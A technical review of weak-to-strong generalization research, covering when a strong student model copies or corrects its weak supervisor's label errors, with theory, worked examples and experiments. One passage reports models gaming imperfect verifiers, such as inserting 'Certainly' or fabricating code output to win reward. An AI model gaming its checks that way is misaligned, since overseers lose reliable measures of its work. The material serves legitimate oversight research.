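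The appendix experiments show that wrong labels can cause a student to make systematic errors it would otherwise avoid. They can't show how common such errors are under a real supervisor, because Burns and colleagues designed the label patterns to be easy or hard to learn. Students could repeat nearly every error written into their prompts and still copy few of the supervisor's errors on the original tasks.

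Retraining the supervisor can show which of its natural errors recur. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) describes a case in which many did not. Five small models, trained with different random seeds, averaged 31% accuracy when multiplying five-digit by six-digit numbers. Keeping only the answers that at least four of the five models agreed on produced a dataset that was 93.3% accurate. But a student may still be able to learn an error that disappears with a new seed, because a single supervisor may make it consistently. Most of these models' wrong answers were too short, which is a pattern a student could learn.

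### Later tests with controlled errors

Few recent weak-to-strong experiments deliberately vary the supervisor's errors. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) varied them by changing how often misleading clues appear in the data. For example, if most cows in the training pictures stand in pastures and most camels in deserts, a supervisor may rely on the background. They prove for a regression model that a student with enough weak labels always beats its supervisor when exceptions, such as cows in deserts, are equally common in both models' training data. If the proportions differ, the student may fail to beat its supervisor however many labels it has. Experiments on image datasets supported the theory. But they did not hold the supervisor's accuracy fixed, so their results don't show the effect of changing only which labels are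 wrong.

Other recent evidence comes from reinforcement learning, where a model produces answers, an automatic checker called a verifier scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The verifier corresponds to the weak supervisor.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) come closest to the equal-accuracy design in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained models on programming problems with three tests each and flipped 10% of the test results in four ways. When they flipped all the results for all of a model's attempts at a problem, Qwen3 8B finished with an average score of 0.883, compared with 0.884 for error-free training. When they flipped individual results independently, it finished at 0.852.

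An answer's expected score from its tests was the same in all four versions, so the difference comes from how the errors were grouped. Training compares a model's attempts at the same problem. Reversing all the scores in such a group together, with probability p, multiplies the average learning signal by 1 − 2p. When p is 10%, the signal is a fifth weaker but its direction is unchanged. Most of the comparisons used only one or two runs. Plesner and colleagues also redrew the errors each time a problem came up, so the verifier had no persistent mistakes for a model to learn.

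In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) gave their verifier persistent mistakes while training two language models on sums of decimal numbers. Random errors delayed learning but had little effect on final performance, whereas a verifier that accepted any answer within a fixed percentage of the truth made learning stall early. They then halved this range so that the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the truth. The verifier was now more accurate at the start of training, since it accepted fewer wrong answers, but the models ended up worse, apparently because training pushed them to overestimate or underestimate.

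The effect of an error also depended on what behaviour it encouraged. When the verifier accepted any answer containing "Certainly", the models mostly added the word to reasoning that was otherwise sound, and performance stalled. When the word was "python", they began writing code and inventing its output, and performance fell to almost zero.

These results may overstate the danger for weak-to-strong training. In reinforcement learning, a model can drift towards answers that the verifier wrongly accepts. With the two-sided range, the share of wrong answers accepted rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps. Weak labels are fixed before the student trains, so their errors can't increase in this way.

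Naturally occurring persistent errors can also be fairly harmless. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models on programming problems using either the original tests, which accept some wrong programs every time, or a much larger set of tests. After 400 steps, the models trained with the larger set scored only 0.20 percentage points higher on new problems, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75 points. The untrained models already wrote the kinds of wrong programs that the original tests accepted, and training did not make these programs more common. Zhang concludes that the tests probably rewarded mistakes the models already made and did not introduce new ones, but limits this conclusion to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and short training runs.

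## Which supervisor errors can a student fail to learn?

A student can fail to learn a supervisor's error if it cannot reproduce that error, or if reproducing it would mean failing to match other labels. With enough labels and training, it tends to learn the supervisor's other errors. Theorists have proved versions of both claims, mostly for students much simpler than a fine-tuned language model. The conditions in these proofs still indicate which kinds of error we should expect a student to copy.

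### An example with three clues

Suppose a film's rating depends on three clues in a review: its plain wording (a), its irony (b) and its references to other films (c). The clues are independent, each averages zero, and each has an average square of 1. Measured from the average rating, the correct rating is

2a + 2b + c

The supervisor can use only the plain wording, while the student can also use irony. Neither can use the references. Both train on unlimited data to minimise squared error.

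The supervisor and the strong ceiling both train on correct ratings. The supervisor learns 2a, and the strong ceiling learns 2a + 2b. The student trains on the supervisor's labels, which equal 2a. These labels don't vary with irony, so the best-fitting weight on irony is zero, and the student also learns 2a.

| Model | Learns | Squared error from irony | Squared error from references | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
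| Supervisor | 2a | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Strong ceiling | 2a + 2b | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Student | 2a | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The references account for 1 unit of the student's error. This is shared difficulty, because neither model can use the references, whatever labels it is trained on. Irony accounts for the other 4 units, which the student copied from its supervisor's labels. The linear-probe experiment in the previous section had the same structure, and its students also gained little over their supervisors.

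Now suppose the supervisor's ratings also vary with d, a quirk of its internal features that is unrelated to the film or the other clues. Its labels become 2a + 3d, and its error rises to 14. If the student has no feature that tracks d, it still learns 2a and its error is still 5. The student's error is now 9 lower than the supervisor's, although the student has learned nothing about irony.

### What the general formula adds

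These results follow from the formula introduced at the start, which gives the student's error as ‖Qf‖² + ‖Pe‖². In the original example, Qf is c, the part of the rating that the student cannot represent. The supervisor's error e is −2b − c, and Pe is −2b, the part of that error that the student can represent.

A student trained on f + e learns P(f + e), so it differs from the truth by Pe − Qf. The term Qf is uncorrelated with anything the student can represent, including Pe, so the student's mean squared error is the sum of the mean squares of Pe and Qf.

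They add only on average, though. On a single review, the student's squared error is

(2b + c)² = 4b² + c² + 4bc

The last term averages to zero over all reviews, but it can be large for any one of them. So even in this simple setting, we can't tell which reviews the student got wrong by copying label errors and which it got wrong because they were difficult.

The supervisor's own error is ‖Pe‖² + ‖Qe‖². Subtracting the student's error gives the student's gain, which Li and Cai write as

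gain = ‖Qe‖² − ‖Qf‖²

The student beats its supervisor only if the supervisor error it filters out is larger than the student's own minimum error, ‖Qf‖². In the original example both are 1, so the gain is zero. Adding the quirk raises the filtered error to 10 and the gain to 9.

The floor measures what is hard for the student, whether or not it is also hard for the supervisor. Suppose the supervisor could use the references and labelled reviews 2a + c, with an error of 4. The student would still learn 2a, with an error of 5, and would do worse than its supervisor because it could not represent c. Strictly speaking, shared difficulty is only the part of the target that neither model can represent. The distinction matters little when the student can do nearly everything its supervisor can, as is usually the case. In the item-by-item comparison described earlier, the supervisor was right and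 the ceiling wrong on only 3% of test items.

The clean split also requires a student that fits its labels as closely as it can. Many students don't, because a penalty on large weights or a short training run shrinks their predictions towards zero. Suppose a student learns exactly half of whatever it is taught, and the truth is 2a. Correct labels lead it to a, with an error of 1. A supervisor that labels everything 4a has an error of 4, but its student learns 2a and makes no error. Such a student can do better with wrong labels than with correct ones, so its excess error over the ceiling can be negative. Li and Cai prove that this interaction disappears for every target and every supervisor error only if the student is an orthogonal projection, as in the three-clue example. They warn that ignoring it in ridge regression, which penalises large weights, can reverse the sign of the estimated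 gain.

The split doesn't carry over to accuracy either. Suppose the task is only to say whether a film's rating is above average. If the three clues follow bell curves, the ceiling is right on 89% of reviews and the student on 73%. If each clue can only be 1 or −1, both are right on 75%, because the ceiling has to guess whenever a and b cancel out. In both versions, the ceiling's squared error is 1 and the student's is 5. The same copied error can therefore lower accuracy by 16 points or not at all, depending on how often it moves an answer to the wrong side of the average.

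Li and Cai focus on how to choose between supervisors. In their simulations, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly over all directions and 0.34 when they were concentrated in some. They leave open whether real supervisors behave like this.

### Misfit

Computing Pe and Qe requires knowing the supervisor's errors. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found a guarantee that uses a quantity we can measure without correct labels. Misfit is the average squared difference between the trained student's predictions and the supervisor's. Under certain conditions,

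student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

The idea is that any part of the weak labels that the student could not fit must have been error. To prove this, let g be the supervisor's function, s the student's function, f the true function, and V the set of functions the student can learn.

1. Training picks the function in V that is closest to the weak labels, so no function in V is closer to g than s is.
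2. Assume that V contains the truth and is convex, which means that any weighted average of two functions in V is also in V. Then V contains every function on the straight line from s to f, that is, s + t(f − s) for t between 0 and 1.
3. None of these functions is closer to g than s, so ‖s + t(f − s) − g‖² ≥ ‖s − g‖². Expanding the left side, dividing by t and letting t shrink to zero gives ⟨f − s, s − g⟩ ≥ 0, where the brackets stand for the average product.
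4. The supervisor's error is ‖f − g‖² = ‖f − s‖² + ‖s − g‖² + 2⟨f − s, s − g⟩. The last term is not negative, so the supervisor's error is at least the student's error plus the misfit.

The points f, s and g form a triangle whose angle at s is at least 90 degrees. If the student can learn every linear combination of its features, the angle is exactly 90 degrees, so by Pythagoras' theorem the gain equals the misfit.

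The proof assumes nothing about how the supervisor works, but it makes three strong assumptions about the student. The first is that V contains the truth. The ceiling would then make no errors, so difficulty plays no part and all of the student's remaining error comes from the labels. The second is that V is convex. This is true when training adjusts only a final linear layer on top of fixed features, but it may not hold when training changes the whole network, as it did in most of the 2023 language experiments. The third is that the student finds the exact best fit, which in general takes unlimited data.

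Charikar and colleagues relax two of these assumptions in a second theorem. If the ceiling has error ε and the student trains on n weak labels, the guarantee still holds, with extra terms proportional to √ε and n^(−1/4). The second term shrinks slowly, since halving it takes 16 times as many labels.

The theorem does not guarantee an improvement even when all its conditions hold. If the student can represent the supervisor's function exactly, it learns that function, so the misfit and the guaranteed gain are both zero. If the student cannot represent the true function, misfit can reflect a loss of accuracy instead of a gain. In the case above where the supervisor labels reviews 2a + c, the misfit is 1, but it consists entirely of correct information that the student fails to learn.

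Charikar and colleagues saw a similar reversal in practice. They first trained small neural networks on 100 artificial regression tasks, with a two-layer network supervising an eight-layer one, and the student's gain almost exactly matched its misfit. When they swapped the two networks, the student got worse by an amount that matched its misfit. The same thing happened without a swap when they gave both networks far less data for learning their features, which left the smaller network with the better features. Misfit measures only how much of the supervisor's labels the student failed to learn, so we need some other reason to believe that this part was wrong.

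They also tested the result on real data, training a large pretrained model to predict properties of molecules from the labels of much smaller models. The student's gain over its supervisor again tracked misfit. One dataset measures how readily molecules dissolve in fat, and they report results on it for eight supervisors. In all eight cases, the student's error was 0.04 to 0.17 higher than the supervisor's error minus the misfit, so the exact inequality failed, as the relaxed theorem allows. That difference between supervisor error and misfit was still useful for choosing between students. The student for which it was lowest had a true error of 1.07, compared with 1.12 to 1.24 for the other seven.

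### Misfit in classification

Language tasks usually train on cross-entropy, which penalises a model according to how little probability it gave the correct answer. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the guarantee to this loss and to a wider family called Bregman divergences, which obey their own version of Pythagoras' theorem. For yes-or-no questions, the measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If two models give "yes" the probabilities p and q, it is

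D(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The new guarantee is that the student's cross-entropy is at most the supervisor's minus the average of D(student‖supervisor). The proof requires training that minimises D(student‖supervisor), but ordinary training minimises D(supervisor‖student), which is a different quantity.

The order can matter a lot. Suppose a student cannot tell two items apart, and the weak labels give "yes" a probability of 0.99 for one and 0.5 for the other. Ordinary training leads the student to predict the plain average, about 0.75, for both. The reversed version leads it to average the log-odds instead, which gives 0.91. The reversed version therefore gives more weight to confident labels, including wrong ones.

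The convexity requirement is also a problem, because the average of two logistic classifiers, the standard linear models for yes-or-no questions, is generally not a logistic classifier. Mulgund and Pabbaraju avoid this by training a weighted average of k classifiers, which adds an error term that shrinks as 1/√k. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) derives a different bound that does not need convexity. None of these results guarantees higher accuracy, because a model can lower its cross-entropy without changing any of its yes-or-no answers.

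Mulgund and Pabbaraju tested their method on four language datasets, with the smallest GPT-2 model supervising three larger ones. All the students had lower loss than their supervisor. Larger students had more misfit and lower loss, consistent with the theory. But the gain was consistently smaller than the misfit, when in theory it should be at least as large, apart from the error term.

The main reason seems to be difficulty. The strong models still had a substantial loss after training on correct labels, so the truth was not among the functions they could learn. Mulgund and Pabbaraju then scored both supervisor and student against the predictions of the best strong model trained on correct labels, instead of against the correct answers, and misfit and gain matched much more closely. Scoring against this ceiling removes errors that the student would have made under any labels, much as subtracting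 the ceiling's error rate does. The theory fits well only after this step, which suggests that difficulty made up a sizeable part of these students' loss.

### Wrong labels among right ones

On the misfit account, a student avoids a supervisor's error only if it cannot express that error. A large network whose weights are all trained can express almost any labelling of its training data, so on this account alone it should copy nearly all of the errors. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give another reason why it might not.

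Suppose a favourable review could be worded in ten common ways, two of which contain "not". The supervisor that marks reviews containing "not" as unfavourable labels those two wrongly and the other eight correctly. A student that gives the same answer to all ten wordings matches eight labels if it answers "favourable" and two if it answers "unfavourable". Fitting the labels as well as it can therefore leads the student to answer "favourable", which corrects the supervisor's two errors. Lang and colleagues call this pseudolabel correction.

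The precise version of the argument requires a definition of each item's neighbourhood, which could be all its fluent paraphrases or all items close to it in the student's internal representation. If y is a neighbour of x, then x must also be a neighbour of y. A student is η-robust at an item if it answers at most a fraction η of the item's neighbours differently from the item itself. With η = 0, it gives the item and all its neighbours the same answer.

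They then take the items of one true class, such as favourable reviews, and split them into those the supervisor labelled correctly and those it mislabelled. Let α be the mislabelled share, which must be below one half. The data satisfy (c, q)-expansion if, for every set U containing more than a share q of the correctly labelled items,

share of mislabelled items that neighbour U > c × share of correctly labelled items in U

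If c is 0.8, for example, any half of the correctly labelled items must include neighbours of more than 40% of the mislabelled ones. The condition only has to hold for sets of items that some student could answer correctly and robustly.

Suppose a student is right on many correctly labelled items. By expansion, those items have many mislabelled neighbours, and a robust student gives these neighbours the same, correct answer. To match the wrong labels, it would have to get the correctly labelled neighbours wrong as well, which would worsen its fit. For a student that fails to be robust on a share ρ of the items, the theorem states that

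student's error ≤ disagreement with the weak labels + α(1 − 3c/2) + 2αρ/(1 − 2α)

as long as q is below ¾(1 − 2α), and the student disagrees with the label or fails to be robust on at most (1 − α + 3cα)/4 of the items.

Suppose the supervisor mislabels 20% of favourable reviews, c is 0.9, and a fully robust student disagrees with 20% of the labels. Without expansion, the student's error could be as high as 40%, because its disagreements might all be new mistakes. The theorem lowers this limit to 13%, below the supervisor's 20% error.

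The bound is loose, though. A perfect student would also disagree with exactly 20% of these labels, but the theorem would guarantee only that its error is at most 13%. For such a student, the theorem guarantees an improvement on the supervisor only if c is above two-thirds.

Earlier results of this kind required the student to give an item and all its neighbours the same answer, which real networks rarely do. Lang and colleagues' result also covers students that are robust on average. If a random item and a random neighbour get different answers 2% of the time, then at most 20% of items can have more than 10% of their neighbours answered differently. In return, the data must meet a stricter expansion condition, which has to hold even when a small share of the links between neighbours is ignored, so that it doesn't depend on a few unusual paraphrases.

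Under this theory, a weaker student can copy more of its supervisor's errors than a stronger one. Lang and colleagues consider a student that sees only which words a review contains, trained by a supervisor that labels reviews by the words "incredible" and "horrible". The student can match every label by putting all its weight on those two words. Its answer then changes whenever a paraphrase drops one of them, so it isn't robust and can reproduce all the supervisor's mistakes.

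### Testing the theory on film reviews

Lang and colleagues tested this on IMDb film reviews. The supervisor labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible" and negative if it appeared less often. Otherwise it gave no label. The student was a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns text into a list of numbers. The neighbours were paraphrases written by language models.

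| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated expansion, c | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Supervisor's error rate | 11% | 33% |
| Student's disagreement with the labels | 12% | 29% |
| Upper limit on the student's error | 5% | 37% |
| Student's actual error rate | 4% | 35% |

The limits come from a slightly tighter version of the theorem, and the student's figures are the worst of five training runs. The theory correctly predicted that the student would fix wrong labels on negative reviews. It gave no such guarantee for positive reviews, where the student did slightly worse than its supervisor.

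Applying the earlier formula for two-answer tasks to these figures suggests that the student repeated roughly 14% of the supervisor's wrong labels on negative reviews and 59% on positive ones. But the student also got nearly a quarter of the correctly labelled positive reviews wrong. It may have applied the supervisor's error pattern too widely, or positive reviews may have been harder for it. To tell which, we would need the error rate of the same classifier after training on correct labels.

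The test is also very small, covering two classes in one dataset, and the estimates of c are uncertain. Checking every set of items is computationally infeasible, so Lang and colleagues trained students on different samples and took the lowest expansion they found. They may have missed sets that expand less, which would make the estimates too high. But they also generated only one neighbour per item for each comparison, which would make the estimates too low.

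The student also did fairly well on reviews that the supervisor had not labelled. Its worst error rates on these were 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones. Lang and colleagues give a similar explanation here, that an unlabelled review can have labelled paraphrases. A student can therefore sometimes make up for missing labels if similar items have mostly correct ones.

### Errors that fill a region

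The argument fails when wrong labels are surrounded by other wrong labels. Most paraphrases of an ironic review are still ironic, so a supervisor that misreads irony will mislabel nearly all of them. A student that treats the paraphrases alike can then reproduce every wrong label. Few of the mislabelled items have correctly labelled neighbours, so c is close to zero, and the theorem guarantees only that the student's error is at most its disagreement with the supervisor plus α.

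Robustness can even increase the number of errors. If the supervisor mislabels six of ten paraphrases, a student that gives all ten the same answer fits these labels best by getting all ten wrong. It copies six errors and adds four of its own. The requirement that α stay below one half doesn't prevent this, because it applies to the whole class rather than to each neighbourhood.

This theory helps explain why the students in the previous section ignored randomly flipped labels but learned their supervisors' systematic errors. A random flip usually leaves an item's neighbours correctly labelled. Systematic errors tend to affect groups of similar items, and the more completely they fill a group, the easier they are for the student to learn.

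Which items count as similar depends on the student. In the representation of a model that understands irony, two ironic reviews may be close together even if they share no words. One of them may also contain a clue the supervisor can use, like the overlapping items described earlier. Shin and colleagues use such items to extend the theorem to those whose only clue is one the supervisor can't use. Let ε be the supervisor's error rate on such items, and let c measure how well items with both kinds of clue expand to the mislabelled ones. If the student is robust and matches the correct labels on the items with both clues, then

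student's error ≤ disagreement with the weak labels + ε − 2cε

where the student's error and its disagreement are both measured on the items with only the hard clue. Suppose the supervisor mislabels half of the purely ironic reviews, the student disagrees with half of its labels there, and c is 0.8. The student's error is then at most 20%. If there are hardly any reviews with both kinds of clue, c is near zero, the limit rises to 100%, and the theorem guarantees nothing.

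We therefore need to know how a real supervisor's errors are arranged in the student's representation, which its accuracy doesn't show. A researcher who has correct labels for some items could check, for each item the supervisor mislabelled, how many of its nearest neighbours in that representation the supervisor labelled correctly. This theory predicts that the student will copy errors on items whose neighbours are mostly mislabelled.

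### Errors the student learns slowly

A student may also avoid an error that it could express without penalty, because it learns the error too slowly. *What Makes a Strong Model?* studies this in linear regression. The supervisor and the student both train by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights slightly after each example. The paper divides the student's features into uncorrelated directions and orders them by how much the data vary along each one. The student learns quickly in directions with large variation and slowly in the others.

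In the simplest version of such training, a student that starts from zero has learned a share 1 − e^(−λτ) of the labels' pattern in a given direction, where λ is the variance along that direction and τ is the total size of the steps so far. At τ = 5, the student has learned over 99% of the pattern in a direction with a variance of 1 and about 5% in a direction with a variance of 0.01. The share of the supervisor's squared error that has passed into the student is the square of the share learned, about 99% in the first direction and 0.2% in the second.

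The paper proves an upper limit on how far the student's error exceeds the best it could achieve. The limit has three parts, which correspond only roughly to copying and difficulty:

| Part | Where it comes from | How it relates to copying and difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Propagated supervisor error | Noise left in the supervisor by its limited training data | Copied in full in directions the student has learned, mostly filtered out elsewhere |
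| Student optimisation error | The student's own limited training | Neither copied nor due to difficulty; more weak labels can remove it |
| Alignment bias | The supervisor's blind spots, and parts of the target the student has not learned | Partly copied, partly a limit of the student or its training |

Because this is only an upper limit, the three parts can't be used to calculate each cause's share of the error. But the paper gives an exact value for the error caused by the supervisor's blind spots when data is unlimited and the supervisor has learned all it can. In the three-clue example, this error is 2, half the copied 4, because the paper defines error as half the average squared difference.

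Slow learning filters out correct information as well as errors. If irony were a direction with little variation, a student that stopped early would make little use of it even with correct labels. The filter is most useful when the truth lies mainly in directions the student learns quickly and the supervisor's errors lie mainly in the others.

The paper's guarantee that a student will beat its supervisor assumes that both models can represent the target completely and that the target involves only a few of the leading directions. Under these assumptions, the supervisor's only errors are noise from its own training. The student filters out most of that noise, and with enough weak labels it does better than its supervisor.

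Some evidence supports the assumption about leading directions. In one test, a small image model supervised a larger one in estimating people's ages from photographs, and the student's learned weights were concentrated in relatively few directions. Among five pretrained image models the paper also compared, the more accurate ones needed fewer directions to retain 90% of their accuracy. These results suggest that the target is often simple in a strong model's representation, but they don't show where the supervisor's errors lie.

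Training noise is also unlikely to cause most of a real supervisor's errors. The retraining figures given earlier for the 12-pair study imply that around 50 errors per 1,000 items depended on the training sample, while the supervisors made about 208 errors per 1,000. If the supervisors were typical of the models in that comparison, roughly three-quarters of their errors would recur after retraining, so filtering out noise would not remove them.

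## Do longer training and more weak labels increase copying?

In many of the 2023 runs, students' accuracy rose and then fell, although the supervisor and its labels stayed the same. Shared difficulty cannot explain the decline, because the test items do not get harder during training. Copying is a likely cause, but forgetting and noisy measurement can produce a similar curve. In some theoretical models, more weak labels can also increase copying, while in others they help the student.

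### Why a rise and fall is informative

Suppose a film's correct rating is 2a + c, where a is the review's plain wording and c is its references to other films, which neither model can use. The supervisor's labels are 2a + 2d, where d is a quirk unrelated to the film. As in the earlier example, a, c and d are independent, average zero and have an average square of 1. The student learns the wording quickly and the quirk slowly, so that by training time τ it has learned a share 1 − e^(−τ) of the first and 1 − e^(−0.01τ) of the second. Its squared error is then

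4e^(−2τ) + 1 + 4(1 − e^(−0.01τ))²

| Training time τ | Wording not yet learned | Difficulty | Copied quirk | Student's total error | Squared distance from weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 5.00 | 8.00 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.54 | 4.46 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 3.62 |
| 50 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.62 | 1.47 |
| 500 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 3.95 | 4.95 | 0.00 |

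The student fits the weak labels increasingly well throughout training, but its error falls and then rises until it nearly equals the supervisor's error of 5. A strong ceiling trained for the same time would have no quirk to copy, so its error would never rise.

The student starts copying the quirk as soon as training begins, but at first it gains more from learning the wording than it loses from copying, so its error still falls. The rise in error after its lowest point therefore leaves out any copying that happened before that point.

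### The 2023 training curves

The early decline in reward modelling described above affected students far more capable than their supervisors. Burns and colleagues found that students closer to their supervisors in capability typically improved until the end of training. In a single pass over the data, longer training also means more weak labels, so these training curves are relevant to both parts of the question.

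To measure the loss in accuracy, they compared each student's final accuracy with its peak accuracy during training, judged by correct labels. On the language tasks, they also compared that peak with the accuracy at a point chosen using only weak labels.

| Task | Compared with | Gain in PGR from stopping at the best true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward modelling | End of training | About 5 points |
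| Language tasks | End of training | 15 points |
| Language tasks | Stopping by weak labels | 10 points |
| Language tasks, large capability gaps | Stopping by weak labels | 15 points |

If the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 90%, a 15-point gain in PGR equals 4.5 points of accuracy, or 45 fewer errors on 1,000 items.

Using held-out weak labels to decide when to stop training can detect memorisation, because a student that memorises individual labels eventually gets worse at predicting the held-out ones. But this method can't detect when a student learns the supervisor's general error pattern, because that makes the student better at predicting held-out weak labels. We would therefore expect to find copying that affects new items roughly in the 10 points that the method leaves unrecovered.

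Burns and colleagues do not count stopping at the best true accuracy as a valid method, because it requires correct labels, which nobody can reliably supply in the situation their experiment represents. A small set of trusted labels might not be enough to choose the stopping point. With 200 of them, the standard error on an accuracy of 75% is about 3 points, so it would be easy to choose the wrong one. The trusted labels might also be more useful as training data.

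### Could noise or forgetting explain the decline?

Choosing the best of several noisy measurements exaggerates the benefit of stopping early. Suppose a student's true accuracy stays constant over ten checkpoints (saved versions of the model), but each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the best of the ten will look about 1.5 points better than the last. With a 30-point gap between supervisor and ceiling, that adds 5 points to PGR, as much as the gain in reward modelling.

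Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their best accuracies may be slightly too high for this reason. But measurement noise should inflate PGR most when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small, because the same error in accuracy is then a larger share of the gap. The observed declines occurred when the capability gap was large, so noise may exaggerate the gains but doesn't explain the pattern. Choosing the checkpoint on half of the test items and measuring its accuracy on the other half would remove most of this bias.

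Forgetting is harder to rule out. Fine-tuning can overwrite useful knowledge from pretraining even when every label is correct, as the chess runs on easy puzzles suggested. But if only the amount of fine-tuning mattered, a student should decline about as much under a good supervisor as under a poor one. The experiments with artificial labels are also evidence against forgetting, because students often kept improving throughout training when the same number of errors were random.

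Copying is therefore the best explanation for much of the decline on the language tasks. The case is weaker for reward modelling, which had no such comparison with random errors. Systematically wrong labels could also make a student forget how to handle an item without teaching it the supervisor's answer. If the student can no longer interpret an ironic review, it will guess, and on a yes-or-no question half of its guesses will match the supervisor's mistake.

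A better test would be to train a ceiling for the same number of steps, check whether its accuracy also falls, and then identify the items the student stops getting right after its accuracy peaks. If the student is copying, these should mostly be items its own supervisor got wrong, and a student with a different supervisor should start getting different items wrong.

### How closely can one model copy another?

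Burns and colleagues expected that unlimited data would lead to perfect imitation. This assumes that the student can represent the supervisor's answers and that training will find a way to reproduce them. The second assumption often fails, as Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) found with image classifiers in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* In many of their experiments, the student had the same architecture as its teacher, so it could in principle have matched the teacher exactly.

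In the easiest case tested, students trained on enough weak labels gave the same answer as their teacher on more than 99% of test images. The teachers were small networks trained on only 200 images of handwritten digits, and their test accuracy was 84 to 86%. They labelled the full set of 60,000 digit images, plus up to about 700,000 images from a related collection.

This result is strong evidence of copying, because difficulty cannot explain the errors. The same network trained on all 60,000 correct labels is more than 99% accurate, so it would make fewer than 10 errors on 1,000 test images. A teacher that is 85% accurate would make 150, and a student that disagrees with it on fewer than 10 images must repeat more than 140 of them. However, the student had no pretraining and no more capacity than its teacher, so it had little to counteract the wrong labels.

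Copying was less complete on photographs from 100 categories. Students trained on relatively few images were more accurate than their teacher. As Stanton and colleagues added up to 50,000 synthetic images labelled by the teacher, the students agreed with it more on test images and their accuracy fell towards the teacher's.

Let p be the teacher's accuracy, W the share of its errors that the student repeats, and C the share that the student corrects. Then

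overall agreement − student accuracy = (1 − p)(W − C)

The teacher and the test images stayed the same, so if agreement rose while accuracy fell, W − C must have increased. Students were repeating more of the teacher's errors relative to the number they corrected. The synthetic images may also have harmed accuracy in other ways, but that alone would not explain why agreement rose.

Even then, agreement on test images stayed below 80%. The main obstacle was that training failed to make the student match the teacher even on the training images. In a simpler experiment, students matched their teacher on 79% of training images after 300 passes over the data and on only 83% after 5,000, although the teacher's own weights would have given them a perfect match. Students that started about three-eighths of the way from random weights to the teacher's reached nearly 100% agreement, while those that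 started further away converged to a different solution.

These results are compatible with what Burns and colleagues expect with unlimited data. More teacher labels made the students more like their teacher, but ordinary training did not come close to producing a perfect copy. Stanton and colleagues found similarly low agreement when they trained models to classify film reviews, so the problem is not limited to images. A pretrained language model may also learn a solution that differs from its supervisor's, because it starts with so much knowledge.

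Stanton and colleagues also ran a version of the supervisor exchange described earlier, using groups of networks that voted together as teachers. A student trained by one teacher often agreed with another teacher nearly as much as that teacher's own student did. In those cases, most of the agreement did not depend on which teacher had supplied the labels, though the comparison did not separate right answers from wrong ones.

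### How many weak labels make an exact copy?

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* gives conditions under which a linear student copies its supervisor exactly. In its simpler model, the supervisor and student use the same p inputs, and both fit their training data exactly, without early stopping or a penalty on large weights. The supervisor trains on noisy data, and the student trains on the supervisor's exact numerical predictions.

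The student then has p unknown weights to find. If p is 2, for example, two labels determine both weights. With p or more labels, only the supervisor's own weights fit, so the student copies every error. With fewer labels, many sets of weights fit equally well, and the student takes the set with the smallest sum of squares.

That choice leaves out part of the supervisor's function. On average, the student keeps more of the function in directions where the inputs vary more. Leaving parts out helps if it removes enough of the supervisor's error to outweigh the useful information lost. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the student loses the same share of useful information and error, and it cannot beat its supervisor.

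In one simulation with 400 inputs, the supervisor trained on 200 examples. Students with fewer than about 17 weak labels did worse than the supervisor on average, because they learned too little. Students with more labels did better than the supervisor, but at 400 labels they copied it exactly and the advantage disappeared.

#### A worked threshold

In the paper's second model, the student has greater capacity than the supervisor. Each uses a fixed number of random combinations of the inputs, called features, rather than the inputs themselves. In one setting, there are 400 inputs, of which only 20 affect the correct answer, and the supervisor has 16 features while the student has 320. The supervisor has unlimited correct data, so its errors come only from having too few features.

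Let q = 20/400 = 0.05 be the share of inputs that matter, w = 320/400 = 0.8 the student's features per input, and L = (20 − 16)/400 = 0.01 the supervisor's shortfall. While the student has fewer labels than features, it beats its supervisor only if the number of labels per input is between the two values of

[w + 3q − L ± √((w + 3q − L)² − 16qw)] / 4

Here w + 3q − L is 0.94 and the square root is 0.494, so the limits are 0.112 and 0.358. With 400 inputs, the range is from about 45 to 143 labels.

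Once labels outnumber the student's features, a different condition applies. The number of labels per input must exceed

2w(w − q) / (w − q − L) = 1.2 / 0.74 = 1.62

or about 649 labels.

| Weak labels | Student compared with supervisor | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 45 | Worse | Too few labels to learn the signal |
| 45 to 143 | Better | The student leaves out enough of the supervisor's error |
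| 144 to 648 | Worse | The fit is unstable, especially near 320 labels |
| 649 or more | Better | The student has too few features to copy the supervisor exactly |

These limits are exact only for very large models, but simulations with 400 inputs followed the predicted curve closely except near 320 labels. At that point, the student has just enough features to fit every label, and small differences in the data can greatly change its weights.

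Perfect copying does not explain the poor results between 144 and 648 labels, since an exact copy would be as accurate as the supervisor. A student that does worse than its supervisor is also making errors of its own, so a drop in accuracy as the number of labels increases is not enough to show copying.

Even with unlimited labels, the student does not copy the supervisor exactly here, because 320 features cannot reproduce every function of 400 inputs. With more than 400 features and more than 400 labels, the student would copy the supervisor exactly.

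It is unclear how far this applies to language models. They have billions of parameters and usually train on far fewer weak labels, so they should be nowhere near exact copying if every parameter counts toward the threshold. But fine-tuning may change a model mainly in a small number of directions, and exact copying could then require many fewer labels.

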